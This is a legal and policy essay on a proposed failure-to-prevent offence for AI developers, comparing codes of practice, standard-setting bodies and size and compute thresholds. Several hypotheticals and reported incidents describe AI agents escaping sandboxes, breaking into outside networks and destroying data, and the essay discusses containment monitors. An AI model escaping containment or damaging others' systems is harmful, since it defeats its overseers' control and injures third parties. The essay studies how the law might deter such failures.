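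This safe harbour covers only the duties listed in section 49, which do not include the separate duty to assess risks. A provider therefore cannot replace its own risk assessment with Ofcom's list of measures. Neither this safe harbour nor the EU's presumption of conformity would apply to a new failure-to-prevent offence unless the legislature extended it.

### The EU code for general-purpose AI

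The European Union has a code for companies that train general-purpose AI models. Independent experts prepared it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). All providers can use its chapters on transparency and copyright. Its safety and security chapter is for the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what the AI Act calls systemic risks, such as helping with large cyberattacks or escaping human control. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act.

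In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories to the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that Meta had declined to sign.

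Following the EU code has less legal effect than following Ofcom's. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), providers of the most advanced models "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A provider that uses neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that it has adequate alternatives. The Act does not say that a provider who follows the code has complied. Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice* notes that one of the code's objectives states that following it does not guarantee compliance.

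The EU confirmed these limits in July 2026 when it amended the Act. According to recital 41 of the amendments (Council of the EU, 2026), the codes have limited legal effect and, unlike harmonised standards, give no presumption of conformity. The amendments also removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. The Commission still has to assess whether a code is adequate, but no EU code now has a status comparable to that of an HSE-approved code.

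Signatories benefit mainly from the regulator's discretion. The Commission's 2025 guidelines, as the trade publication PYMNTS reported, let its AI Office consider a provider's adherence when monitoring compliance and treat the provider's commitments as a mitigating factor when setting fines. This benefit grew on 2 August 2026, when the AI Office began enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. The office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

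### What happens when the code is out of date

Any code for AI will probably be out of date for part of its life. Ofcom's first codes came into force nearly 17 months after the Online Safety Act became law, even with a statutory deadline for drafting. How an outdated code affects a trial depends on the legal weight the legislature has given it.

| Legal effect | Example | Defendant followed it | Defendant did not follow it | Who benefits if it is out of date |
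|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory guidance | Home Office fraud guidance | The court takes this into account but may still convict | The court may accept different procedures | Neither side automatically |
| Burden-shifting code | HSE's approved codes | Good evidence, but section 17 gives no protection | The court takes the matter as proved unless the defendant complied in another way | The prosecution, if the defendant used a newer method that it cannot easily prove was as good |
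| Presumption | EU harmonised standards | The authority must show that the defendant did not comply | The defendant must show compliance in another way | A defendant that followed it, until the other side proves that this was not enough |
| Safe harbour | Ofcom's codes | The law treats the defendant as having complied | The regulator examines the alternative measures | A defendant that followed it, even if the measures no longer work |

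The EU code is closest to advisory guidance, although the Commission's confirmation that it is adequate would probably impress a court.

Suppose the only containment measure in a code written early in 2026 had been to run agents in a sandbox. After the July break-ins, OpenAI concluded that sandboxing alone was not enough. If another developer had followed the code that autumn and its agent had escaped, a safe harbour would have protected the developer completely. Under a presumption, the prosecution could have used OpenAI's account to argue that the code's measures were inadequate. Under advisory guidance or a burden-shifting code, the developer would have had to explain why it had added nothing after July.

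A code can also become outdated when it still requires a method that nobody needs. A burden-shifting code is then harshest on the defendant, because a developer that has adopted a better method has to prove that it is better. The most inventive developer might have the least evidence for this, because new methods have the shortest track records.

### A burden-shifting code in an AI offence

Copying section 17 word for word into an AI offence would achieve almost nothing. The section helps the prosecution with matters that it has to prove, and under Slabe's proposal those would not include the developer's precautions. A drafter would need a different rule, which might say in plain words:

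*If the developer did not follow a provision of the code that was relevant to how the harm happened, the court must find that its precautions were not reasonable, unless the developer proves that it did something else that protected people at least as well.*

The developer already has to prove that its precautions were reasonable, so this rule would add less than section 17 does in workplace cases. It would still change what the jury has to decide. Without a code, a developer that had never tested its shutdown procedure could ask the jury to excuse the missing test in light of its precautions as a whole. Under the rule, its other precautions would not make up for the missing test unless they dealt with the same danger.

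The rule would also make it easier for prosecutors to prepare a case, because they could start from a measure that an official body had already found practicable instead of relying entirely on expert witnesses who might disagree with one another.

The rule could matter much more if judges weakened the reverse burden. In English law, a defendant under a legal burden must prove its defence. Under an evidential burden, it only has to produce enough evidence to raise the defence, which the prosecution must then disprove beyond reasonable doubt. In *R v Davies* (2002), the Court of Appeal accepted a legal burden on employers as justified, necessary and proportionate. In *R v Keogh* (2007), it read a reverse burden in the Official Secrets Act as evidential only, to protect the right to a fair trial.

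An AI offence aimed at companies looks more like *Davies*, since the developer chose to run a risky business and knows what precautions it took. But if a court followed *Keogh*, a prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the developer had not taken reasonable precautions, while specialists disagreed about the safeguards. Proving that the developer had ignored a specific clause of the code would be far easier. The code might not fully solve the problem, because a court that thought the main burden unfair could weaken the burden attached to the code in the same way.

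### A developer that departs from a clause

A careful developer might have good reason not to follow Measure 8.1 of the EU code exactly. It requires providers to allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Roughly, the owners manage the risk, the support staff help and check them, the assurance staff tell the board independently whether the arrangements work, and the board oversees everyone. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), this part of the code is about who at a provider is responsible.

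Suppose a legislature has given this clause burden-shifting effect. A developer with 70 staff fills three of the roles but makes nobody inside the company responsible for assurance, because the only engineers who could judge its containment system are the ones who built it. Instead it hires an outside laboratory, which attacks the system every month, has access to the unreleased models and reports directly to the board. The developer cannot end the contract for two years. The board records its reasons for this arrangement at the time. Fourteen months later, an agent escapes through an unknown flaw in a supplier's software and destroys a stranger's database.

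The prosecutor would argue that the developer had not followed the clause, and that the clause was relevant because assurance is supposed to find weaknesses in containment. The developer would then produce the laboratory's 14 reports, which identified nine weaknesses, and the dates on which its engineers fixed them. The developer should win this point. An outsider with full access and a secure contract is probably a better check than an employee reviewing a colleague's design, and certainly better than one reviewing their own. The developer would still have to prove that its other precautions were reasonable, because the clause covers only who does what.

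The result should be different if the laboratory had tested only the public model, or if the developer could have dismissed it after an unfavourable report. The board's record also matters, because the jury should be much more sceptical if the company had forgotten the role and thought of the laboratory as a substitute only after the harm, although the laboratory's work would still carry some weight.

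The developer might also argue that it had complied with the clause. The European Commission interprets the measure by its ordinary wording, the surrounding law and its purpose, and considers proportionality. A court that emphasised purpose and proportionality might decide that an outside laboratory was enough for a company of this size. The Commission published this interpretation more than 15 months after the code, and included a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1 because that measure most needed clarification. A code with criminal consequences would need this kind of explanation when it is first published.

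### Certainty and the ceiling on effort

Fairness is the best argument for giving codes legal weight. People should be able to find out what the criminal law requires before they act, and a developer cannot tell from the phrase "reasonable precautions" whether 20 attempts at a hacking task are enough or whether somebody must watch the monitors at night. Small companies would benefit most, because they cannot afford to commission their own research on every question. A code would also make it less likely that two juries reach opposite conclusions about the same safeguard.

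With a safe harbour, companies might do no more than the code requires. Suppose a precaution that the code does not mention costs $200,000 a year and reduces the annual chance of a serious incident from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. If every incident led to a $50 million fine, the precaution would save the developer an average of $1 million a year in fines, far more than it costs. But under a safe harbour, a developer that followed the code would pay no fine either way, so the criminal law would give it no reason to spend the money. Customers and civil claims might still give it one, but a criminal offence should not rely on them. A safe harbour would also give developers a strong reason to lobby for an undemanding code, so it would matter more who writes it.

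A burden-shifting code avoids most of this problem because a developer that follows it can still be convicted. Its milder fault is that it discourages developers from departing from the code even when that would be an improvement. A company with a promising new monitor might keep the old one that the code recommends, since it would never have to justify that choice. Allowing alternatives reduces the problem only if courts accept reasonable evidence for them, such as a test of both monitors on the same attacks. If courts demanded years of operating data, developers could not replace a method in a field that changes every few months.

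A legislature could reasonably combine a burden-shifting rule for breaches with limited protection for developers that follow the code. The court would presume that a developer had taken reasonable precautions on the matters covered by the clauses it had followed. The developer would lose that protection if the prosecution proved that it knew, or should have known, that the recommended measure was not working. For example, a developer whose logs showed three earlier escapes from the recommended type of sandbox could not rely on the sandboxing clause. Developers would have less certainty than under a safe harbour, but the uncertainty would mainly affect those that had some warning of a problem. For dangers that the code did not mention, a developer would have to prove in the ordinary way that its precautions were reasonable.

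## Who should decide what is adequate?

If a code can decide trials, whoever writes it has a great deal of power. Four kinds of body could set the standard for AI developers: courts and juries, public regulators or institutes, standards bodies, and the developers themselves. Ideally the body would understand the technology and keep pace with it, be independent of the companies, have some democratic authority, and tell companies what the criminal law expects before they act. Each candidate is weak on at least one of these.

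| Candidate | Technical knowledge | Speed | Independence from developers | Democratic authority | Fair warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts and juries | Borrowed from expert witnesses | Years after the harm | Strong, though the experts may have industry ties | Citizens apply a test that legislators wrote | Poor, because juries give no reasons |
| Regulators and institutes | Good if they can see unreleased models | Months for guidance, often more than a year for a statutory code | Good, unless they depend on companies' goodwill | Strong if a statute gives them powers | Good once they publish |
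| Standards bodies | Good, but much of it comes from company staff | Usually years | Doubtful | Indirect | Fair, but companies often have to buy the text |
| Developers | The best | Weeks | None | None | Good for the company that wrote the rules |

### Courts and juries

If a legislature enacted only Slabe's wording, juries would set the standard case by case. Suppose an agent escaped from a hacking evaluation that had an internet connection. The prosecution's expert says a competent developer would have cut the connection, and the defence's expert replies that an offline test would have been unrealistic. An English judge can exclude an opinion that has no reliable scientific basis, and can order the experts to meet before trial and list what they agree on. The jury might then only have to decide whether a simulated internet would have served the test equally well.

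Jurors cannot run the test themselves, so they have to judge the experts. They can consider whether an expert's assumptions match the facts, whether the expert has done this kind of work, who is paying them and how well their opinion held up under cross-examination. They may reject both opinions. Judging experts can work well when one has overlooked something, but it is much harder when two good experts disagree, as they often would about AI safeguards.

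In *R v Cannings* (2004), the Court of Appeal quashed a mother's convictions for murdering two of her babies. It warned that prosecutions which depend on a serious disagreement between reputable experts will often be unsafe. The prosecution had the burden of proof, so doubt among the experts helped the defendant. Under Slabe's offence, the same doubt would help the prosecution. That is fair for facts that only the company knows, but harsh for scientific questions that nobody has answered. A legislature could reduce the problem by telling juries to ask whether a competent developer could reasonably have made the same choice with the knowledge available at the time.

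Other companies would learn little from jury verdicts. Whether procedures were adequate is a question of fact, so one jury's answer does not bind the next. Appeal courts publish reasons, but mostly about whether the judge explained the law correctly. Many corporate cases end in a guilty plea or a deferred prosecution agreement and never reach a jury. Ten years after the Bribery Act came into force, Clare knew of only one contested trial of the defence. AI trials would probably be even rarer, because there are far fewer frontier developers than companies that might pay a bribe.

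Verdicts would also come late. The jury convicted Skansen four years after the company stopped the last payment. At that pace, a jury would consider the July 2026 break-ins in 2030, and OpenAI would probably have replaced the models involved several times by then.

A judge sitting alone would, unlike a jury, give written reasons. Sir Brian Leveson recommended in 2025 that judges try serious and complex fraud cases without a jury, and a legislature could adopt the same arrangement for an AI offence. But the trial would then lose its main democratic element.

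English courts tolerate a good deal of vagueness in criminal law. In *R v Misra* (2004), two doctors convicted of gross negligence manslaughter argued that the crime was too uncertain because the jury had to decide whether their negligence was bad enough to be criminal. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument. A developer would therefore probably fail if it argued that "reasonable precautions" was too vague to be law, even if the phrase gave it little practical guidance.

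### Regulators and institutes

A regulator can tell companies what it expects before anyone is hurt. It can also inspect several developers and compare their safeguards. A jury cannot do this, and competitors will not let one another do it. The regulator would need access to the developers' systems, but no public body in Britain has a right to that access.

The AI Security Institute has the most expertise of any British public body in this field. According to Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, it cannot compel companies to engage with it, and if it finds a serious risk it can only advise the developer and warn ministers. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the Institute. The Institute later regained early access to the main American models,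 according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, but the companies could withdraw it again.

Money is less of a problem for the Institute. AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the budget of its American counterpart at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the Institute's own.

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models, but Britain still has no statute on frontier AI. On 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Mondaq does not expect the next King's Speech, in which the government announces its planned laws, until late 2027 at the earliest. A private member's bill to ban superintelligence has no government backing and is unlikely to pass. The government has also rejected amendments to a cybersecurity bill that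 would have let ministers shut down dangerous AI systems as a last resort, arguing that Britain cannot "simply turn AI off" (Mondaq, 2026).

In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. In September Britain and every other G20 country had endorsed the Carolina Principles, non-binding American guidelines that discourage a single AI regulator by urging governments to make rules sector by sector and avoid creating new bodies to govern AI (Business Standard, *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*).

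On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that he wanted international agreement on four guardrails. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists them:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
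- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and it stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The guardrail on independent checks comes closest to a procedures defence, because it concerns how well a company manages its risks. But the experts would need a legal right to enter the company and a test of good management to apply, and Burnham has proposed neither. He hopes that G20 leaders will sign a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027.

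Burnham also promised that the AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026. As of early December, the Institute did not appear to have done so. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that the standards are meant for discussion, so they would not bind a developer or a court. A prosecutor could still offer them at trial as evidence of what was practicable, as HSE's inspectors do with industry guidance. Britain has separately agreed to develop interoperable AI security standards with Canada, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026).

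Giving the Institute powers could damage the cooperation it relies on now, because a company might stop sharing its concerns if a regulator could use them against it. Ritchie takes this objection seriously and would keep the Institute and the regulator as separate bodies with strict limits on what they tell each other. He also points out that a warning from the Institute could already expose a company to a negligence claim. A failure-to-prevent offence would make such a warning more dangerous to the company, because it would be excellent evidence that the company had known of the risk. Keeping those warnings out of court would protect cooperation, but the jury would lose some of the most reliable evidence available. Ritchie's arrangement seems worth losing that evidence when companies volunteer the information, but a company should not be able to hide a test result just by sending it to the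 Institute.

In the United States, people also disagree about whether the federal government or the states should decide. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a debate over a federal bill that would stop states from making some AI rules for three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected that "Three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who leads a technology industry association, wanted one national approach because he thought conflicting state rules were expensive, especially for small companies. His point has some force for a criminal offence, since a developer runs the same model in every state. But a single standard that nobody could change for three years would soon be out of date.

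### Private regulators with a public licence

Governments could also get technical knowledge by letting private companies regulate. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the best-known proposal of this kind in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum acceptable rate of serious incidents, and license private regulators, which would compete to develop tests, rules and monitoring tools that achieved them. Every developer would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator. The government would check the regulators' results and withdraw the licences of those that failed.

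The division of labour is attractive because elected politicians would decide how much risk to accept, while specialists whom a government could not afford to employ would work out how to control it. A private regulator could also change its methods quickly, without the consultation that an official code needs. English legal services are already regulated partly in this way. A public board oversees several approved regulators, and some firms can choose between them. California's new scheme for verifying AI systems and the FRONTIER Act also use parts of this idea.

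Critics doubt that the government could tell a good private regulator from a bad one. Suppose the acceptable risk of a serious incident is 1 per cent per developer per year, and a careless regulator supervises four developers that each have a 5 per cent risk. There is about a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) that none of them would have an incident in five years, in which case the government would have no reason to withdraw the regulator's licence.

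Developers could also choose whichever regulator asked the fewest questions. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that created mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used a game-theory model to study how governments should pay private regulators. When regulators earned rewards only for catching unsafe companies, companies learned to adjust their behaviour to how closely regulators were looking, and regulators had little reason to develop better tests. It worked better to pay regulators routinely and withhold the money when they missed something they should have found. The model is simplified, so it is evidence about incentives, not about how a real market would perform. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*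 (2026) similarly warns that a badly built system could protect AI companies more than people.

For a procedures defence, a private regulator's approval should therefore count only as ordinary evidence, like an audit.

### Standards committees

Standards bodies gain legitimacy from their open procedures and, in Europe, have a formal legal role. Two committees do most of the work on AI standards. Subcommittee 42, which ISO and IEC run jointly, produced ISO/IEC 42001, and Joint Technical Committee 21 of CEN and CENELEC writes the European standards. National standards bodies, such as Britain's BSI, are the members of both committees and nominate experts to draft the text. These experts are supposed to contribute their own knowledge, but their employers usually pay for their time.

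Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in *Bias Baked In* (2025) that 55 per cent of 143 members of the European committee worked for companies or consultancies, and under a tenth represented civil society. It argued that large technology companies were helping to write the rules that would apply to them.

Defenders of the system reply that companies employ most of the people who know how to build AI, and that a standard written without them might be impossible to follow. Members also have to reach a broad consensus, so one company cannot dictate the text. Both points are fair, and the group's count measures attendance rather than influence. But the need for consensus can also favour industry. If half the committee objects to a numerical limit on risk, the easiest compromise is to require each company to set its own limit, which is roughly what ISO/IEC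 42001 does.

A charity may be unable to pay someone to attend meetings for years. Governments could reduce the imbalance by funding independent experts, which would cost much less than creating a regulator.

Standards bodies also work slowly. The European Commission requested AI standards in May 2023, and the European bodies adopted the first one in July 2026.

Fair warning is another problem, because ISO sells its standards. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public interest required free access to certain toy safety standards, since they formed part of EU law. A legislature should likewise make a standard free to read before letting it affect a criminal trial, because nobody should have to pay to find out how to comply with the criminal law.

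### Developers

Developers know most about their own models and can change their safety rules quickly. English law once let the medical profession set its own standard of care. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor was not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepted the doctor's conduct. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that a court could reject a professional opinion that had no logical basis. *Bolam* would suit AI badly, because medicine has many thousands of practitioners with duties to their patients, while a handful of competing companies develop frontier models. The rule in *The T.J. Hooper*, that a whole industry can be careless, fits AI better.

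Some developers now say they should not set the standard alone. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws were no longer enough. He wanted qualified third parties to test models for dangers involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. He also wanted a government agency that could block unsafe models, much as aviation regulators certify aircraft (The Decoder, *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*).

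Amodei went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) lists what he wants in legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators with employee-like access, a limit on how fast models can improve their successors, and a link between the pace of development and progress on safety. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that state agencies or licensed third parties would run the tests, and that the risk assessments would cover training and internal use as well as release.

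The evaluators matter most for a procedures defence. Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* reports that Amodei wants them to judge independently whether a company's safety practices and risk controls are adequate, which is almost exactly what a jury would have to decide. He also thinks that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability when they fail to take reasonable care. He was discussing civil claims, so he has not endorsed a criminal offence, but the same reasoning would count against including a safe harbour in one.

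thezvi raises the main objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He supports independent audits of risk reports but asks who would decide what the reports must contain and whether they are good enough. He thinks a company could game the reports if it wanted to, and says that embedded evaluators have not received the full access that developers promised. Some politicians want much more than audits. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, responded to Amodei by calling for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

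Developers' views are useful but should not be decisive. Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build its successor, while Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait. The difference is understandable, because a company that waits alone falls behind its rivals, whereas a legal rule would delay them all. But if the standard depended on what companies did voluntarily, it would be 14 days, even though one of their own leaders thinks at least 60 would be better.

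Other executives disagree about the government's role. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that OpenAI's leaders have called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, said in September that companies should be responsible for safety and that governments should regulate only actual harm. A failure-to-prevent offence would partly suit Huang's view, because it applies only after harm. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, objects to using the case for liability as an argument against regulation. A legislature that passed the offence but refused to create a regulator would make this mistake, since juries would have no official guidance.

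### Dividing the work

An AI offence could divide the work as workplace safety law does. Parliament would require reasonable precautions by statute, a regulator would write the code with technical advice from the AI Security Institute, and a court would make the final decision on whether precautions were adequate. The regulator could borrow from standards and developers' frameworks without having to follow them.

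Sharing the decision among these bodies would make up for several of the weaknesses each has alone. A jury would have an official starting point, and companies would know what to do before they released a model. The regulator would not need the industry's consent, but an elected minister or Parliament would have to approve the code. If the code turned out to be wrong, the court could still acquit a developer with a better method or convict one that had ignored an obvious danger.

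The arrangement has also lasted for half a century. Accidents at work killed 651 employees in Great Britain in 1974, when the Health and Safety at Work Act became law, and 124 workers in the year to March 2025. Part of that fall came from the decline of mining and heavy industry, and nobody can say how much the codes contributed.

The best argument against a layered system is that the layers would not be independent. Developers would supply much of the Institute's information, their staff would sit on the standards committees, and many expert witnesses would have worked for them. If the whole industry wrongly believed that a type of monitor was reliable, the regulator might put the monitor in the code, and the jury might then acquit a developer because it had followed the code. In American discrimination cases, judges increasingly accepted employers' policies without asking whether they worked,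 which suggests that courts might not correct such a mistake.

A regulator that both wrote the code and prosecuted offences would have another reason to be lenient. If a developer had followed the code and still caused a disaster, a conviction would suggest that the code was inadequate, so the regulator might prefer to call the disaster unforeseeable. It would also need specialists who could earn far more working for the companies they inspected.

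These are good reasons to design the layers carefully, but not to leave the decision to one body, because a jury without a code would hear the same industry experts and a standards committee would include many of the same people. A legislature could make the layers more independent by giving the regulator a legal right to see unreleased models and incident records, leaving prosecutions to a separate body, and letting the judge appoint a publicly funded expert. It could also make each clause of the code expire after a year unless the regulator renewed it, so that outdated clauses would not stay in force by default.

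Britain already has the court and could borrow the statutory test from section 199, but it has no regulator to write the code. If Parliament created the offence before the regulator, a developer's directors would have to guess what a jury would think reasonable, with only voluntary guidance and other companies' frameworks to help them. Parliament could avoid this by passing the offence now and delaying its start until the first code was ready. It did this with the fraud offence, which came into force ten months after the Home Office published its guidance.

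## How should the standard vary with a developer's size and its models' capabilities?

Whoever wrote the first code would have to decide whether a company with 20 staff needs the same precautions as one with 5,000. Parliament has been inconsistent about size. It left smaller organisations out of the fraud offence, but the Bribery Act applies to businesses of any size, so prosecutors could charge Skansen, which had 30 staff. Lawmakers writing rules for frontier AI have mostly sorted companies by the computing power they use to train a model, and several have added a financial threshold.

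### Where the laws draw their lines

| Law or bill | Computing used in training | Size | Period for measuring size |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK fraud offence | No test | Two of three: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million, total assets above £18 million | Financial year before the offence |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Heavier duties if annual revenue is above $500 million | Previous calendar year |
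| EU AI Act (systemic risk) | More than 10²⁵ operations | No test | None |
| FRONTIER Act, lowest tier | More than 10²⁶ operations | No test | None |
| FRONTIER Act, large | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Previous 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, very large | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Previous 36 months |

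An operation is one arithmetic step by a computer, and 10²⁶ is a one followed by 26 zeros. The British figures are in the Home Office guidance. The American state figures first appeared in *California SB 53* (2025), and legislators copied them into New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the bill that the Illinois General Assembly passed.

The EU's compute threshold allows exceptions in both directions. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has high-impact capabilities and therefore poses systemic risks. The provider can argue that its model does not pose such risks, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing them.

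The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November. Each of the bill's higher tiers would carry all the duties of the tiers below, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026).

### What each measure stands for

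Revenue and headcount indicate what a company can afford. The computing power used to train a model roughly predicts what it will be able to do. An evaluation measures that ability directly, but only once the model is trained.

From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions that determine which developers the state's law covers. It has to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply to it, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can check. Computing power does fairly well on all three criteria, because engineers have to budget for it in advance. Measured capability does badly on all three, but it comes closest to what matters in a trial, which is the harm the model could do to other people.

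Size tests can miss a company that is well funded but has no revenue. Suppose a laboratory has 60 staff, £2 billion from investors and no customers. It meets the British fraud offence's threshold for assets but not those for employees or turnover, so it is too small to be covered. It would not be a large frontier developer in California, New York or Illinois either, however much it spent on training. New York's original Act would have covered it if it spent more than $5 million on computing for one model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The FRONTIER Act counts spending but also requires revenue, so the laboratory would stay in the lowest tier. Drafters could fix this by making either spending or revenue sufficient.

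A size test based on old accounts can also lag behind a company's growth. A company whose turnover rises from £5 million to £300 million in a year might count as small under the British test for the whole of that year. The U.S. House of Representatives bill reduces this delay by requiring the figures to be recalculated on the first day of every month.

Computing power is a misleading measure of a model's capability because engineers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less of it. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, a company could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations two years from now using an eighth as many, which is far below the American threshold and only just above the European one. A company can also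 use distillation, training a small model on the answers of a much larger one. The New York State Senate's original bill counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model, but the amended definition does not mention distillation.

The same threshold will eventually cover too many models as well. Only a handful exceed 10²⁶ operations now, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Most of those 200 will presumably be well behind the best. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, so they could exempt unremarkable large models but could not bring in a small model that had become dangerous. This is despite the bill's requirement that they take account of more efficient algorithms.

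California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may be needed then. But they had already removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition by regulation, according to the California State Assembly, so it will not change until they pass another law.

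If a legal duty began only when a developer's own evaluation showed that its model had passed a threshold, developers would have a reason to test badly. Even a good evaluation may not settle how dangerous a model is, as Anthropic found with biological weapons. A legislature would do better to use computing power to decide who must test and report, and to let the jury decide from all the evidence how dangerous the model was.

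### Precautions in proportion to the danger

An offence that applies only after serious harm has less need for a size limit than a law that imposes many reporting duties. A small company whose chatbot suggests recipes will almost never cross Slabe's harm threshold, and his list of elements includes no minimum size. It is harder to decide what a court should expect of a small company that does cross the threshold.

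The standard should require precautions in proportion to the danger. Legislators in California and New York wrote that safety depends on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". HSE, which enforces workplace safety law, is more explicit. It tells its staff to ignore a company's size and finances when judging whether it has reduced a risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so a factory cannot leave a machine unguarded because it is short of money.

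Suppose an isolated test environment costs £400,000 a year and guards against a break-in that would cause £30 million of damage. If the model is good at hacking, the environment might cut the annual chance of a break-in from 4 per cent to 1 per cent. That prevents £900,000 of expected damage a year, so the developer should pay for it whether it has 20 staff or 5,000. If the model is much weaker, the chance might fall only from 0.5 to 0.2 per cent, which prevents £90,000 of expected damage a year. The environment would then cost more than four times the damage it prevented. A court might well call that grossly disproportionate, and the developer could use something cheaper.

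A company's size should affect how it organises its precautions. Under the Ministry of Justice's bribery guidance, a small organisation may brief its staff orally where a large one would need extensive written material. An AI developer with 20 staff does not need a risk committee, and its safety case might be six pages long, but it still needs dated records.

Small developers could reasonably complain that equal precautions favour companies that can already afford them. California's legislators had some sympathy with this complaint, and they raised the revenue threshold for SB 53's heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million in response to the bill's opponents. But those duties mostly concern writing, publishing and reporting, so a legislature can exempt small companies from the paperwork without letting them run a dangerous agent on an open network. A small company can also reduce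 the risk by running ten agents instead of a thousand, or by running them only when someone is at work to watch.

### Three developers and the same harm

Suppose an AI agent at each of three companies breaks into a stranger's network and does £30 million of damage, which is enough for the offence.

One is a large laboratory with 5,000 staff, $20 billion of revenue and a correspondingly large training budget, so it exceeds every threshold in the table. Its own tests had shown that the model could break into well-defended networks. The agent escaped from an internal test at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, when nobody was monitoring it. The laboratory has a published framework, a favourable audit and a 200-page safety case, but its defence should probably fail. A night shift would have cost about £1 million a year, and the laboratory can hardly argue that it lacked the money or the people.

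The next company has 45 staff, £900 million from investors and a turnover of £3 million. It trained a specialised hacking model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations. The company is too small for the British fraud offence and used too little computing power to be covered by any American law in the table, although European regulators would presume that its model posed systemic risks. None of these thresholds should decide the case. The company's tests found that its model was about as good at hacking as the large laboratory's, so the jury should expect equally good containment.

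The company can fairly say that 45 people cannot watch monitors day and night. It would have a good defence if it had therefore shut down its agents every evening, blocked outside connections and paid specialists to attack its test environment, and the agent had still got out through a flaw nobody knew about. Its defence would be very poor if it had left the agents running unwatched all night for lack of staff.

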